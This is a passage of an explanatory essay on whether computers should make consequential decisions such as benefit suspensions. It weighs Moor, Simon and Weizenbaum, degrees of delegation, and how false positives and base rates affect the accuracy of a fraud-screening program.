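# Should computers make consequential decisions? Weighing errors against gains in accuracy

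## What it means for a computer to make a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of computer programs to decide questions about people that officials, doctors, judges or managers would otherwise decide. Some programs apply fixed rules that people have written, such as stopping a payment if a form has not arrived. Others use past cases to estimate how likely it is that a claim is fraudulent or that a patient has a certain infection. All of them sometimes make mistakes. People disagree about which consequential decisions should be delegated to these programs. A decision is consequential if it seriously affects someone's liberty, health, income, safety or legal position. Delegating a decision means giving a computer the authority to make it, not just using the computer to inform a person who decides.

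A benefits office might require claimants to confirm their circumstances once a year. If the deadline passes with no confirmation on file, a program suspends their payments without an official looking at the case first. What has the office handed over to the program?

New Zealand has a similar scheme. Under the *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025*, which came into force on 2 March 2026, people on certain benefits face a review at least once every 52 weeks. The Ministry of Social Development (2025) said in advance that it would use automated decision-making for parts of these reviews. Within months, payments stopped that should have continued. Tom Evison, who is 84, handed in his documents on 21 July, a week before his deadline, and still lost his Disability Allowance and Winter Energy Payment. His fortnightly income fell by about $200 until the ministry paid him back the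 following week, the Otago Daily Times reported in *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*. A review found payment errors of $2.5m, according to a later article in the same newspaper, *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*.

In its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), the ministry blamed a gap in the legislation, which failed to exempt the Winter Energy Payment, and a backlog of paperwork after managers underestimated the work involved. Neither cause was a program misjudging a claimant. People had settled much of Evison's case before July, by drafting the rule and planning the staffing. An inquiry into what a computer decided therefore has to separate the program's part from what people had already done.

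### Being able to decide and being allowed to

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, regardless of what led to the selection, as someone does when picking a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating and evaluating the possible courses of action, as a checkers player does before moving a piece.

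A program that compares a date with a file decides only in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does. It selects "suspend", but legislators and officials did the investigating and weighing when they wrote the rule. Moor argued that computers can also decide in the broad sense, and his paradigm was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The program could not look up the answer, because no known procedure guaranteed a win or a draw at checkers and a complete search would have involved some 10^40 choices of moves. Instead, it looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial, a weighted sum whose terms stood for features of the board. By playing many games, some against itself, it learned which features mattered and adjusted the weights, until it beat a champion. Moor did not think that using a polynomial disqualified the program, since a person could choose moves by the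 same method, only more slowly.

Some critics hold that deciding must be conscious. Moor replied that people often choose food or clothes without any awareness of why, and that drivers in heavy traffic make complex decisions while thinking about something else. This is the weakest of his replies, because the distracted driver is still a conscious being, and a critic who thinks that deciding requires a mind can accept the example and keep the objection. But the objection matters little to the practical dispute, since the claimant whose money was stopped still owes rent whether or not the process that stopped it made a decision in the fullest sense.

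A more important objection is that only people decide, and that they merely use computers to do it. Moor thought this confused the ability to decide with the power to decide, which requires being in the right situation and having the authority. Many people may have the ability to make a United States president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, yet the president is still a decision maker. People can give a computer decision-making power in the same way, so the fact that they use it does not show that it decides nothing. Moor also had a practical reason for saying that computers make decisions. Delegating decision-making power means delegating control, and anyone who describes the computer as a mere instrument will tend to underrate how much control people have given it.

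Lawmakers can explicitly give a computer the power to make decisions. At the end of May 2026, the New Zealand parliament passed another welfare law, which lets the ministry approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under specified provisions, with safeguards, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The ministry said the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT. Such a law can authorize a system to decide benefit cases, but evidence is needed to show whether it decides them well.

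The power to decide is also separate from responsibility for the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher John Ladd warned that when computers take over tasks from people who were responsible for them, this creates the illusion that the computers have taken over the responsibility too. Moor grants that a computer can cause an outcome without being legally or morally responsible for it, so an office that delegates a decision to a computer is still responsible for delegating it.

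### Degrees of delegation

An office can give a program part of the power to make a decision. The table lists five arrangements for suspending a benefit and what happens in each if the responsible official is ill, busy or inattentive and does nothing.

| Degree | What the program does | If no official acts |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows that a claimant's declared income differs from the tax record | Payment continues |
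| Recommends | Advises the official to suspend the payment | Payment continues |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the suspension and carries it out once an official agrees | Payment continues |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the suspension and carries it out after a set period unless an official stops it | Payment stops |
| Acts alone | Suspends the payment with no opening for an official to step in beforehand | Payment stops |

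The largest step is from approval to veto, because it reverses what happens when an official does nothing. Up to approval, a backlog of unchecked cases protects the claimant, but from veto onward it costs the claimant money. Evison's allowance stopped because nobody had checked his papers in time, so the scheme counted the ministry's delay against him. Strictly, only the two lowest rows of the table are delegation, but an official who approves every suspension without reading it has delegated the decision in practice.

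Ladders like this one go back to the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how operators remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the two engineers wanted to counter the notion, held by most people at the time, that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, though the original report had never set out to provide any. The complaint is still a useful caution, because a ladder describes how much power a program has without showing how much it should have.

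The idea has spread beyond submarines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with many steps) by risk, traces its levels to Sheridan and Verplank and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. The approver's level combines two rows of the table above, because the agent acts alone on routine steps and waits for approval on dangerous ones.

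The same program can therefore have more control over one decision than over another. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review. The department insists that staff will always decide the selected cases, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The model only informs the decision about payment, but it has much more influence over who undergoes a review, a process campaigners describe as intrusive and stressful. It also matters when people can step in. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, distinguishes being able to override a computer case by case from being able to do so through periodic reviews. An office that gives up case-by-case control can still examine a year's suspensions and withdraw the program.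 That protects next year's claimants, but it helps this year's only if the office repays them.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the office uses a program to look for fraud in 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The program flags 180 of the fraudulent claims, but also 490 honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
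| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 490 honest claimants under suspicion are false positives, which are cases the system acts against when it should not. The 20 frauds that the office keeps paying are false negatives, which are cases the system lets pass when it should act.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the program decides correctly. Here that is 180 plus 9,310 out of 10,000, or 94.9%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the program was right to flag, which is 180 out of 670, or 26.9%. Nearly three in four of the people flagged are honest, so an official who hears "95% accurate" would be seriously mistaken to conclude that a flagged claimant is almost certainly a cheat.

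Another defect of accuracy as a measure is that it counts every case equally. A rule that flags nobody gets all 9,800 honest claims right and all 200 fraudulent ones wrong, so it scores 98%. That is 3.1 percentage points higher than the program's score, even though the rule catches no fraud. Compared with this rule, the program gets 180 more fraudulent claims right and 490 more honest claims wrong.

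The cause of both oddities is the base rate, which is how common the thing looked for is among all the cases. In this example it is 2%. The program catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants, but the honest are so numerous that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the frauds. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of frauds caught and f the share of honest claimants wrongly flagged, then

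precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

With s = 0.9, f = 0.05 and b = 0.02, this gives 0.018 / 0.067, the 26.9% found above. If 20% of claims were fraudulent and s and f stayed the same, the program would catch 1,800 frauds and wrongly flag 400 honest people, and precision would rise to 81.8%. If the base rate were 0.2%, precision would fall to about 3.5%. The precision a vendor reports for one population may therefore be of little use in predicting precision in another.

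The Administrative Fairness Lab, a critic of the British trial, found that only 21% of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error, according to IBTimes UK. Most reviews therefore find no such error. The figure does not measure the new model's precision, because it covers reviews in general and a payment error need not be fraud.

Many programs give a probability for each case instead of just a flag, and the office picks a threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more frauds but troubles more honest people, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Choosing it sensibly requires the probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims given a 70% chance of fraud should turn out to be fraudulent. But calibration alone isn't enough. A program that gave every one of the 10,000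 claims a 2% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help an investigator decide which claims to examine.

### Clear and fuzzy standards

This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which 200 claims are fraudulent. According to Moor, that kind of assumption is safe under clear standards, where every decision, or series of decisions, can be plainly classed as correct or incorrect. His example is a bet on a horse, which either wins or does not. A bettor's competence can be judged by his record, however well or badly he explains his choices. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions cannot be plainly classed this way, such as the choice of a career or a professor's grades. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so an evaluator has to examine the reasons given for them. Most decisions lie between these extremes.

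Moor argued that a computer's competence can be assessed even where the standards are fuzzy, and he used the example of MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action, and it could explain why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapy acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure measures agreement with specialists rather than accuracy as defined above, and Moor noted that the specialists sometimes disagreed among themselves about the right treatment.

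Benefit decisions vary in how clearly they can be judged right or wrong. It is clear whether a form arrived by 28 July, but much less clear whether a claimant had a good reason for missing the date. Fraud, which usually depends on what somebody knew and intended, falls in between. Even when the standard is clear, the office may lack the information to tell whether a decision was correct. It learns the truth about the claims it investigates but seldom about those it approves, so it would have no record of the 20 missed frauds in the example. A published accuracy rate for such a system depends on someone's judgment about which cases to count as errors.

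Should people withhold some decisions from computers, however well the computers perform? Moor would withhold only the choice of basic goals and values, while others would withhold much more. For every remaining decision, people must still settle which errors are acceptable, such as how many honest claimants an office may wrongly cut off for each fraud it stops.

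## Simon's argument for handing decisions to computers

Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist who helped found research on artificial intelligence, expected computers to become capable of nearly every decision that managers make. He argued this in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) and *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), and returned to the subject in *What Computers Mean for Man and Society* (1977). His case rests on a theory of how people decide. If someone can describe a manager's judgment step by step, a computer can carry out the same steps, and the choice between manager and computer depends largely on cost.

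### Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions

Simon called a decision programmed if it is routine and the organization has a set procedure for making it. A nonprogrammed decision is novel and ill-structured, so no procedure is ready for it. Klahr and Leavitt, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, give a large manufacturer's payroll as an example of a programmed task. It recurs regularly, and the firm can assign each of its known steps to a particular clerk. Their example of an ill-structured task is deciding whether to expand a plant, which managers tend to handle in loose groups without fixed roles. Scheduling a factory's production lies somewhere between the two. Simon himself described a continuum, according to Mowshowitz (1977), in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*.

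Clerks following a rulebook can make "programmed" decisions in this sense without a computer. In the benefits office, stopping a payment because a form is missing is a programmed decision, while deciding whether to have annual reviews at all is a nonprogrammed one. The distinction depends on how routine the decision is for the office, not on how much it affects the claimant, so a programmed decision to suspend a payment can still leave someone unable to pay the rent.

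In a 1957 lecture, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell described three ways a problem can be ill-structured. It may involve words instead of numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Its goal may be vague, like the quality of an educational system. Or it may have no practical algorithm, meaning no computational procedure will reliably solve it. Simon and Newell conceded that most executive decisions, and certainly most of the very important ones, were closer to the ill-structured end, where mathematical methods had made little progress.

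Organizations make some of these problems routine without computers. Klahr and Leavitt describe how new problems often reach top managers vaguely defined. The managers define them more clearly and pass them down as tasks, and their subordinates define them further until a fixed procedure exists. Simon made the bolder claim that computers would also learn to handle problems that were still ill-structured.

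### Judgment as information processing

Simon's argument began with the limits of human judgment. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he modelled people as making satisfactory decisions instead of optimal ones (Ruhl, 2023, *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior*). People lack the information, time and computing power to compare every option, a condition he called bounded rationality. They rely instead on heuristics, simplified rules that find an acceptable answer with reasonable effort. For example, a manager who needs a clerk hires the first good applicant instead of ranking everyone who could do the job.

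Simon next argued that researchers can discover these heuristics and write them into a program. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had built one that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one usually takes some sense of which lines are worth trying. The researchers also used the program to predict how people would behave when solving the same problems. Simon concluded that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged only to humans.

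Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon later gave a definition of sorts in remarks to Creative Computing (1983). He would test whether a person was thinking by setting them a problem, and he saw no reason to test a computer differently. The test does not address consciousness, but it suits an employer who wants to know whether a program can do a manager's work.

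The evidence was a more serious weakness. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs. Besides the theorem prover, he mentioned a computer that designed small electric motors from customers' specifications and another that played a fair game of checkers. Each program started with a goal that somebody had stated precisely, such as a valid proof or a motor that met its specification. The programs showed that a computer could work with symbols and search usefully without a guaranteed method, but they provided very little evidence that it could handle vague goals. A program may be able to draft a sick-leave policy, but somebody still has to decide how far the policy should favour the staff over the budget.

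These programs also did not find their own problems. The theorem prover, for example, started with a theorem already chosen. Simon divided decision-making into three phases, which Mowshowitz lists as intelligence (looking for conditions that call for a decision), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice. Klahr and Leavitt observed that for top managers, identifying the problem is often harder than solving it.

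### Comparative advantage

A computer that can make a decision may not be the cheapest way to get it made. Simon discussed this in his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, the subject of *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002). Simon wrote that predicting machines that think and decide "says nothing of how we shall use them". He expected the division of work to follow comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the tasks at which they are relatively best, even if somebody else is better at all of them.

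Simon supposed that computers were a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with decisions of equal quality. Firms would then use computers for the investments and executives for the grievances.

This result depends on the price of computing. If an executive costs $100 an hour and a computer does an hour's worth of investment decisions in a hundredth of an hour, the computer is cheaper as long as its time costs less than $10,000 an hour. For grievances, the limit is $1,000. At $5,000 an hour, the computer makes the investment decisions and the executive handles the grievances, as Simon said, but at $50 an hour the computer is cheaper for both. Comparative advantage gives some reason to expect that the executives would find other work, but it does not guarantee that they would keep any particular decision.

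Simon also pointed out that designers can make a mechanism effective in a complicated environment either by making it more adaptable or by simplifying the environment. Langlois compares the second method to laying railway tracks, which let a fast but inflexible machine cross rough country. A benefits office does something similar when it replaces an interview with a form. The form lets a simple program make the decision, but claimants whose circumstances don't fit it may be worse off. Simon assumed equal quality for the sake of his example, but a change like this puts that assumption in doubt.

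### Factual and value premises

In *Administrative Behavior*, Simon distinguished between a decision's factual premises, which are claims about the world that evidence can in principle confirm or refute, and its value premises, which are claims about what is worth pursuing. For example, an office can test the factual premise that annual reviews reduce overpayments. But data alone cannot establish the value premise that the saving justifies cutting off some people who are entitled to their money. On this view, a decision can be correct only relative to its aims, so people have to supply those aims.

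This leaves less to people than it first appears, because many aims are means to something else. A minister may want fewer overpayments in order to keep public support for benefits. Whether fewer overpayments would have that effect is a factual question, and a computer might give useful advice on it. Simon saw ends as forming a hierarchy in which each level serves the one above, so factual argument can inform the choice of every end except those at the top.

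In practice, value premises also enter at much lower levels. A programmer who picks the threshold for a fraud program has made a value judgment, perhaps while thinking of it as a technical setting. Simon's distinction can help an office recognize such judgments, but the office still has to search for them.

### The forecasts

In the 1957 lecture, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

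The chess forecast came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Langlois, Simon told an interviewer in 1994 that all his predictions except the chess one had come true, and that it was off by only a factor of four. In a 1998 email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the set a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make the same predictions again. This assessment is generous, because neither the music forecast nor the psychology forecast has a clear standard of success in Moor's sense. Critics disagree about music, and "qualitative statements" about programs could cover a great deal of psychology.

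His broader forecasts are easier to check, and they failed. In the 1960 essay he predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than twenty-five years". He also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces that sentence to the 1965 book, while *This week in The History of AI* traces it to the 1960 one. Whichever date is right, the deadline had passed by the end of 1985, and no such machines existed. Simon was more cautious about physical work, and rightly expected eyes, hands and legs to be harder to replace than problem-solving.

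Systems of 2026 have come much closer. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many had proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The theorem forecast now looks early rather than foolish. Progress on open-ended work is more mixed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, with people still setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had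 originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two case studies prove little in general, but they suggest that these systems are still better at carrying out a defined task than at judging what would count as a good answer.

### Intuition and the practice of judging

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg dates his doubts about Simon's view of intuition to his own *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977), which followed a correspondence between the two men. Simon treated intuition as a process that a program could reproduce, but experienced people often can't state the rules they follow. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, Langlois adds that Simon may have been wrong to see heuristics as a second-best substitute for exact analysis. For some complex problems, human rules of thumb may be the better method.

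Simon argued in *Making Management Decisions* (1987) that intuition is past analysis hardened into habit, which lets an expert recognize a familiar pattern and respond at once. If he was right, intuition is not a separate faculty that computers lack. Even if he was wrong, a program can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules, as Samuel's checkers program did when it adjusted its own weights. Tacit knowledge is therefore an obstacle to programming a manager's judgment by interviewing the manager, but a program could still learn from the manager's past decisions. It may also learn the manager's mistakes.

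Abbe Mowshowitz, a computer scientist, objected that Simon's three phases make a manager look like a scientist who observes, forms hypotheses and picks the best one. Scientists, at least ideally, seek the truth, but managers seek whatever advances the organization's ends. Mowshowitz argued that when an organization adopts Simon's picture, its members take those ends as given, then forget about them and argue over methods.

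His example was welfare. Because computers are good at tracking transactions, officials who set out to reform a welfare program end up controlling fraud and standardizing reports. He expected caseworkers to become data-gathering policemen with heavier caseloads. He also thought that judgment, like a motor skill, has to be cultivated, and that people who rarely use it gradually lose it. An office that left the value premises to its staff might then find that the staff could no longer weigh them well.

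Mowshowitz admitted that he could only guess at the effects on caseworkers, and that computers might give claimants a better chance of receiving what they were entitled to. He still thought that humane systems were incompatible with the drive for bureaucratic efficiency. That seems too strong, because an office could search the same records for people who have never claimed money they are owed, if its managers and ministers chose to. But his narrower point still holds. Formally leaving decisions about values to people does little good if the available technique quietly determines which values the office pursues.

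Simon's argument makes it hard to maintain that computers are incapable, in principle, of making a manager's decisions, but it does not establish who should have the authority to make them. In his own example, executives handle grievances because computers are more useful elsewhere, so the executives would lose that job too if computing became cheap enough. The example does not address whether an employee is entitled to have a person hear the complaint. In *Perspectives on the Computer Revolution*, Pylyshyn and Bannon placed Simon's 1977 paper directly after an essay by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who attacked Simon's position and held that people should keep some decisions even if computers become able to make them.

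## Weizenbaum's argument that some decisions should be withheld

Weizenbaum, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, conceded more to Simon than most critics did. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He also thought it wrong to conclude that computers will never do something just because nobody yet knows how to make them do it. His objection was moral, and his main examples were the decisions of judges and psychiatrists.

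Weizenbaum had a personal reason for choosing psychiatry. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist in conversation, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. In his review of the book, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) reports that Weizenbaum was moved to write it when people responded to one of his programs as if it were an empathic companion. Some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs, and in 1966 Kenneth Colby and his colleagues had suggested that a single computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour.

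### The steps of the argument

Weizenbaum's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can say in advance how intelligent a computer might become.
2. What an intelligence understands depends on the life that formed it.
3. A computer cannot live a human life, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.
4. Where a decision involves those concerns, a computer can reach even a correct answer only on grounds that people should not accept.
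5. People should therefore not give computers such decisions.

Weizenbaum's claim about a formative life covers two kinds of knowledge. The first comes from having a human body. *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) quotes his example of knowledge that comes partly through movement and that nobody could acquire without a hand. He thought people gain the second kind only because other people have treated them as human beings. Someone could describe either kind in symbols for a computer, but he held that the description would always lose something people need for some purposes.

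In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum called this process socialization and limited the conclusion to "a certain range of human affairs". His argument does not rule out a firm giving its payroll to a computer. Benjamin Kuipers, then at the same university's artificial intelligence laboratory, reached a similar conclusion with a less dramatic argument in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). He pointed out that social scientists can say a good deal about how much culture a professional and a client need to share. An intelligent computer would be a poor judge or psychiatrist, he argued, because an enormous cultural gulf would separate it from people. Kuipers considered this a technical judgment about suitability and saw no need for a moral one.

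Suppose a benefits claimant misses the deadline for her annual review because her husband has died and she has left her post unopened for six weeks. An official who has lost someone may understand at once why she didn't open it. A program might also excuse her, because its records show that recently bereaved claimants often miss deadlines and usually turn out to be entitled to their money. Kuipers would worry that the program might get other cases wrong. Weizenbaum would object even if it excused all the right people, because it would be relying on a statistical pattern without understanding grief.

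This objection needs a further premise. Even if computers lack some human knowledge, the ethical claim that people should refuse their correct decisions does not follow. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan found a possible link in the book's statement that an individual is dehumanized whenever he is treated as less than a whole person. On Buchanan's reading, the argument is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems, so it is wrong to make computers deal with human affairs that require understanding and empathy.

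Buchanan doubted that the moral premise was as simple as it looked, noting that it is desirable to treat people as anonymous when they vote. The same is true of some benefit decisions. A claimant whose form arrived on time does not need an official to understand her, and she may be better off if nobody weighs her character or her accent. The premise is more plausible where someone asks for mercy, or where a decision depends on what an experience meant to the person who had it. Weizenbaum therefore needed to show which decisions call for attention to the whole person, and Buchanan complained that the book left readers to work out much of this themselves.

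Later summaries often add a distinction between deciding and choosing. In Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, for example, deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, while choosing results from judgment and makes people human. Neither Moor nor the reviewers of 1976 attribute this distinction to Weizenbaum. The contrast between judgment and calculation is certainly his, since the book's subtitle is *From Judgment to Calculation*, and *Judging Computation* treats it as a central dichotomy in his work. But in the passage about judges that Moor quotes, he says that computers "can make judicial decisions" and objects to the grounds for those decisions. A reader who takes the distinction between deciding and choosing as his main argument could easily think he was denying that computers have some ability, rather than arguing that people should not use it.

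### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum also argued that many programs had become so complex that nobody understood the basis for their decisions. This argument doesn't depend on whether a computer can understand grief. In an essay about compulsive programmers, Weizenbaum (1975) described a programmer who keeps modifying a program he only partly understands. Each change breaks parts of it, because the program is a shapeless collection of processes that interact almost by chance.

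He feared that managers, doctors and officials would then stop feeling responsible for the results. An official who follows a written rule can read it and object to it. But if nobody can say why a program suspended a payment, neither the official nor the claimant can challenge the reason.

Buchanan accepted the complaint about complexity but proposed a different remedy. He drew from the book the standard that competent managers understand the basis for a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override them. He also argued that programs become less dangerous if they can show their reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about their assumptions. Buchanan was one of the researchers behind MYCIN, a medical program that could explain its advice on infections, which gave him both some reason for hope and a professional stake in the answer.

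Lederberg, who had worked with Buchanan on a program for identifying chemical structures, went further. He expected that some complex problems could be solved only with programs that grow beyond what any author writes in detail. He wrote that nobody should trust such a program just because its designers were clever, since it would have become another experiment, "to be validated only by experience". This rule is sensible where experience can reveal mistakes, as it does when a chemist can check a molecule's structure. It protects the bereaved claimant less, because an office that wrongly rejects her excuse may never learn of the mistake.

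Explanations have a similar weakness, because a program could print a clear and persuasive reason for rejecting her excuse even if that reason had little to do with how it reached the result. Buchanan's remedy worked for MYCIN because the program built its explanations from the same rules it used to reach its conclusions.

### Applications to reject outright

The book also describes two classes of application that Weizenbaum thought computer scientists should renounce. He called projects in the first class obscene and thought that merely contemplating them ought to disgust any civilized person. One example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to computers. He also included projects that would substitute a computer for a human function involving respect, understanding and love, such as computer psychotherapy.

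The other class consists of applications that obviously have irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. Weizenbaum's example, which Downes quotes, was automatic speech recognition. He believed that the American military wanted it as a step toward an automated battlefield, and that governments would use it to listen to telephone calls. He later pointed to press reports that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort almost all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States.

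Weizenbaum thought that computers could create irreversible commitments that nobody had intended. In a passage quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, he observed that once a computer is thoroughly enmeshed in a structure, nobody can remove it without fatally damaging the whole. For example, a benefits office that automated its reviews and then dismissed its caseworkers could switch off the program in an afternoon, but it would need years to hire and train replacements.

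Lederberg was less confident than Weizenbaum that anyone could identify the dangerous innovations. He conceded that speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but it might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. Later developments support his doubt. People now dictate messages to their phones and deaf people read live captions, while eavesdropping remains a serious worry. Following Weizenbaum's rule in 1976 would have prevented both the benefits and the risk.

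Buchanan objected that almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects, including research on energy, transport and communication. The criterion excludes far too much research. It is more useful to an office about to install a system, because staff there can at least ask how hard it would be to go back.

The appeal to disgust is harder to defend. Scientists have since connected brains to computers to help paralysed people move a cursor by thought, and few civilized people find that obscene. Buchanan was also troubled by Weizenbaum's suggestion that researchers who stop dangerous work should not have to explain why. He asked how the public and its representatives could make informed decisions if scientists gave no reasons for halting a project or for continuing it.

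Weizenbaum wrote that his judgments had moral force only for himself, and he urged others to refuse to do what their own consciences told them was wrong. Buchanan replied that nobody knows what another person's conscience tells him, so hearing that he consulted it is not much comfort.

### The quarrel with McCarthy

The book's most hostile reviewer was John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. He circulated a draft review over the computer network in the spring of 1976, Weizenbaum answered on 16 April, and McCarthy wrote a rejoinder within days. They argued partly about the politics of the Vietnam War and academic appointments, and each accused the other of arguing by association. They also disagreed about what would count as a successful treatment, a question that still matters.

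McCarthy argued in his review that once a program was capable of psychiatry, people should discuss its use in terms of costs and benefits, and that calling it obscene settled nothing. Weizenbaum took him to mean that there could be no objection to a machine that "cured" people. He replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that severs connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what it does to the patient and even to the surgeon. He believed that therapy by machine would spread an image of what it means to be human that would be too damaging to human culture.

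He explained this with the example of surgeons, who have to distance themselves from a patient to cut into living flesh. He accepted that distance as necessary, even though it means treating the patient as an object. But some surgeons come to see everybody that way, including themselves. He thought patients must never be encouraged to see themselves as mere objects, and he feared that computer therapy would necessarily encourage this.

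*Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976) answers that lobotomy is not a cure if it destroys essential parts of the personality. The dispute was partly about the word "cure", since both men counted damage to a personality against a treatment. But McCarthy's definition covers harm that doctors can find in the patient, and he proposed to debate whether a psychiatric program would be immoral given medicine's customary precautions for testing efficacy and side effects. Weizenbaum also worried about people who would never be patients. If a society came to regard therapy as information processing, the harm would not show up as a side effect in any trial.

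McCarthy thought researchers needed to understand mental processes better before working on a computer therapist, so he was defending the freedom to try rather than a particular program. He feared that if critics could label a line of research obscene, others would look for ways to stop it, and he asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of such research. Weizenbaum had said that he wanted dangerous views discussed rather than suppressed, but he had not given a definition of obscene research that the student could use.

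McCarthy disputed the claim that a computer's intelligence must be alien by pointing out that people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's, despite having very different experiences. The example shows that a mind can do without much of the usual sensory experience. It has less force against the rest of Weizenbaum's premise, because deaf-blind people have human bodies, learn through touch, and grow up among people who treat them as human beings. To rebut that part, McCarthy would have needed an example in which none of these conditions held.

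McCarthy's objection to blaming "rationality" for bad results from computers was stronger. If an official puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he wrote, the assumptions are at fault. This correction is helpful to an office deciding what to delegate. When a fraud program wrongly flags seasonal workers because someone assumed that incomes are steady, the remedy is to change the assumption, and withdrawing all such decisions from computers would be an overreaction.

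Lederberg rejected much of the book and described most of Weizenbaum's case against artificial intelligence as repeated assertions of personal faith. He nevertheless agreed that the knowledge underlying compassion and judgment requires the lifelong experience of having been human, so many realms would remain uniquely human. He added that people should demand the same experience of the humans they trust for moral leadership.

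The argument had cooled somewhat by the autumn, when Buchanan was planning to publish the three reviews together as a Stanford memo. Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to Buchanan that his own comments on Lederberg's review no longer applied because Lederberg had revised it. Lederberg (1976) said he had changed one sentence. Weizenbaum also wrote that McCarthy did not seem inclined to change his review.

### Lack of information or lack of competence?

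Weizenbaum compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture, who must decide on grounds inappropriate to the context. Three years later Moor objected that this comparison confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. He granted that people may have good reasons to deny outsiders the power to decide, but argued that an informed outsider can decide competently. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community, and a computer may be very good at deciding how to treat a bacterial infection even though it never has one.

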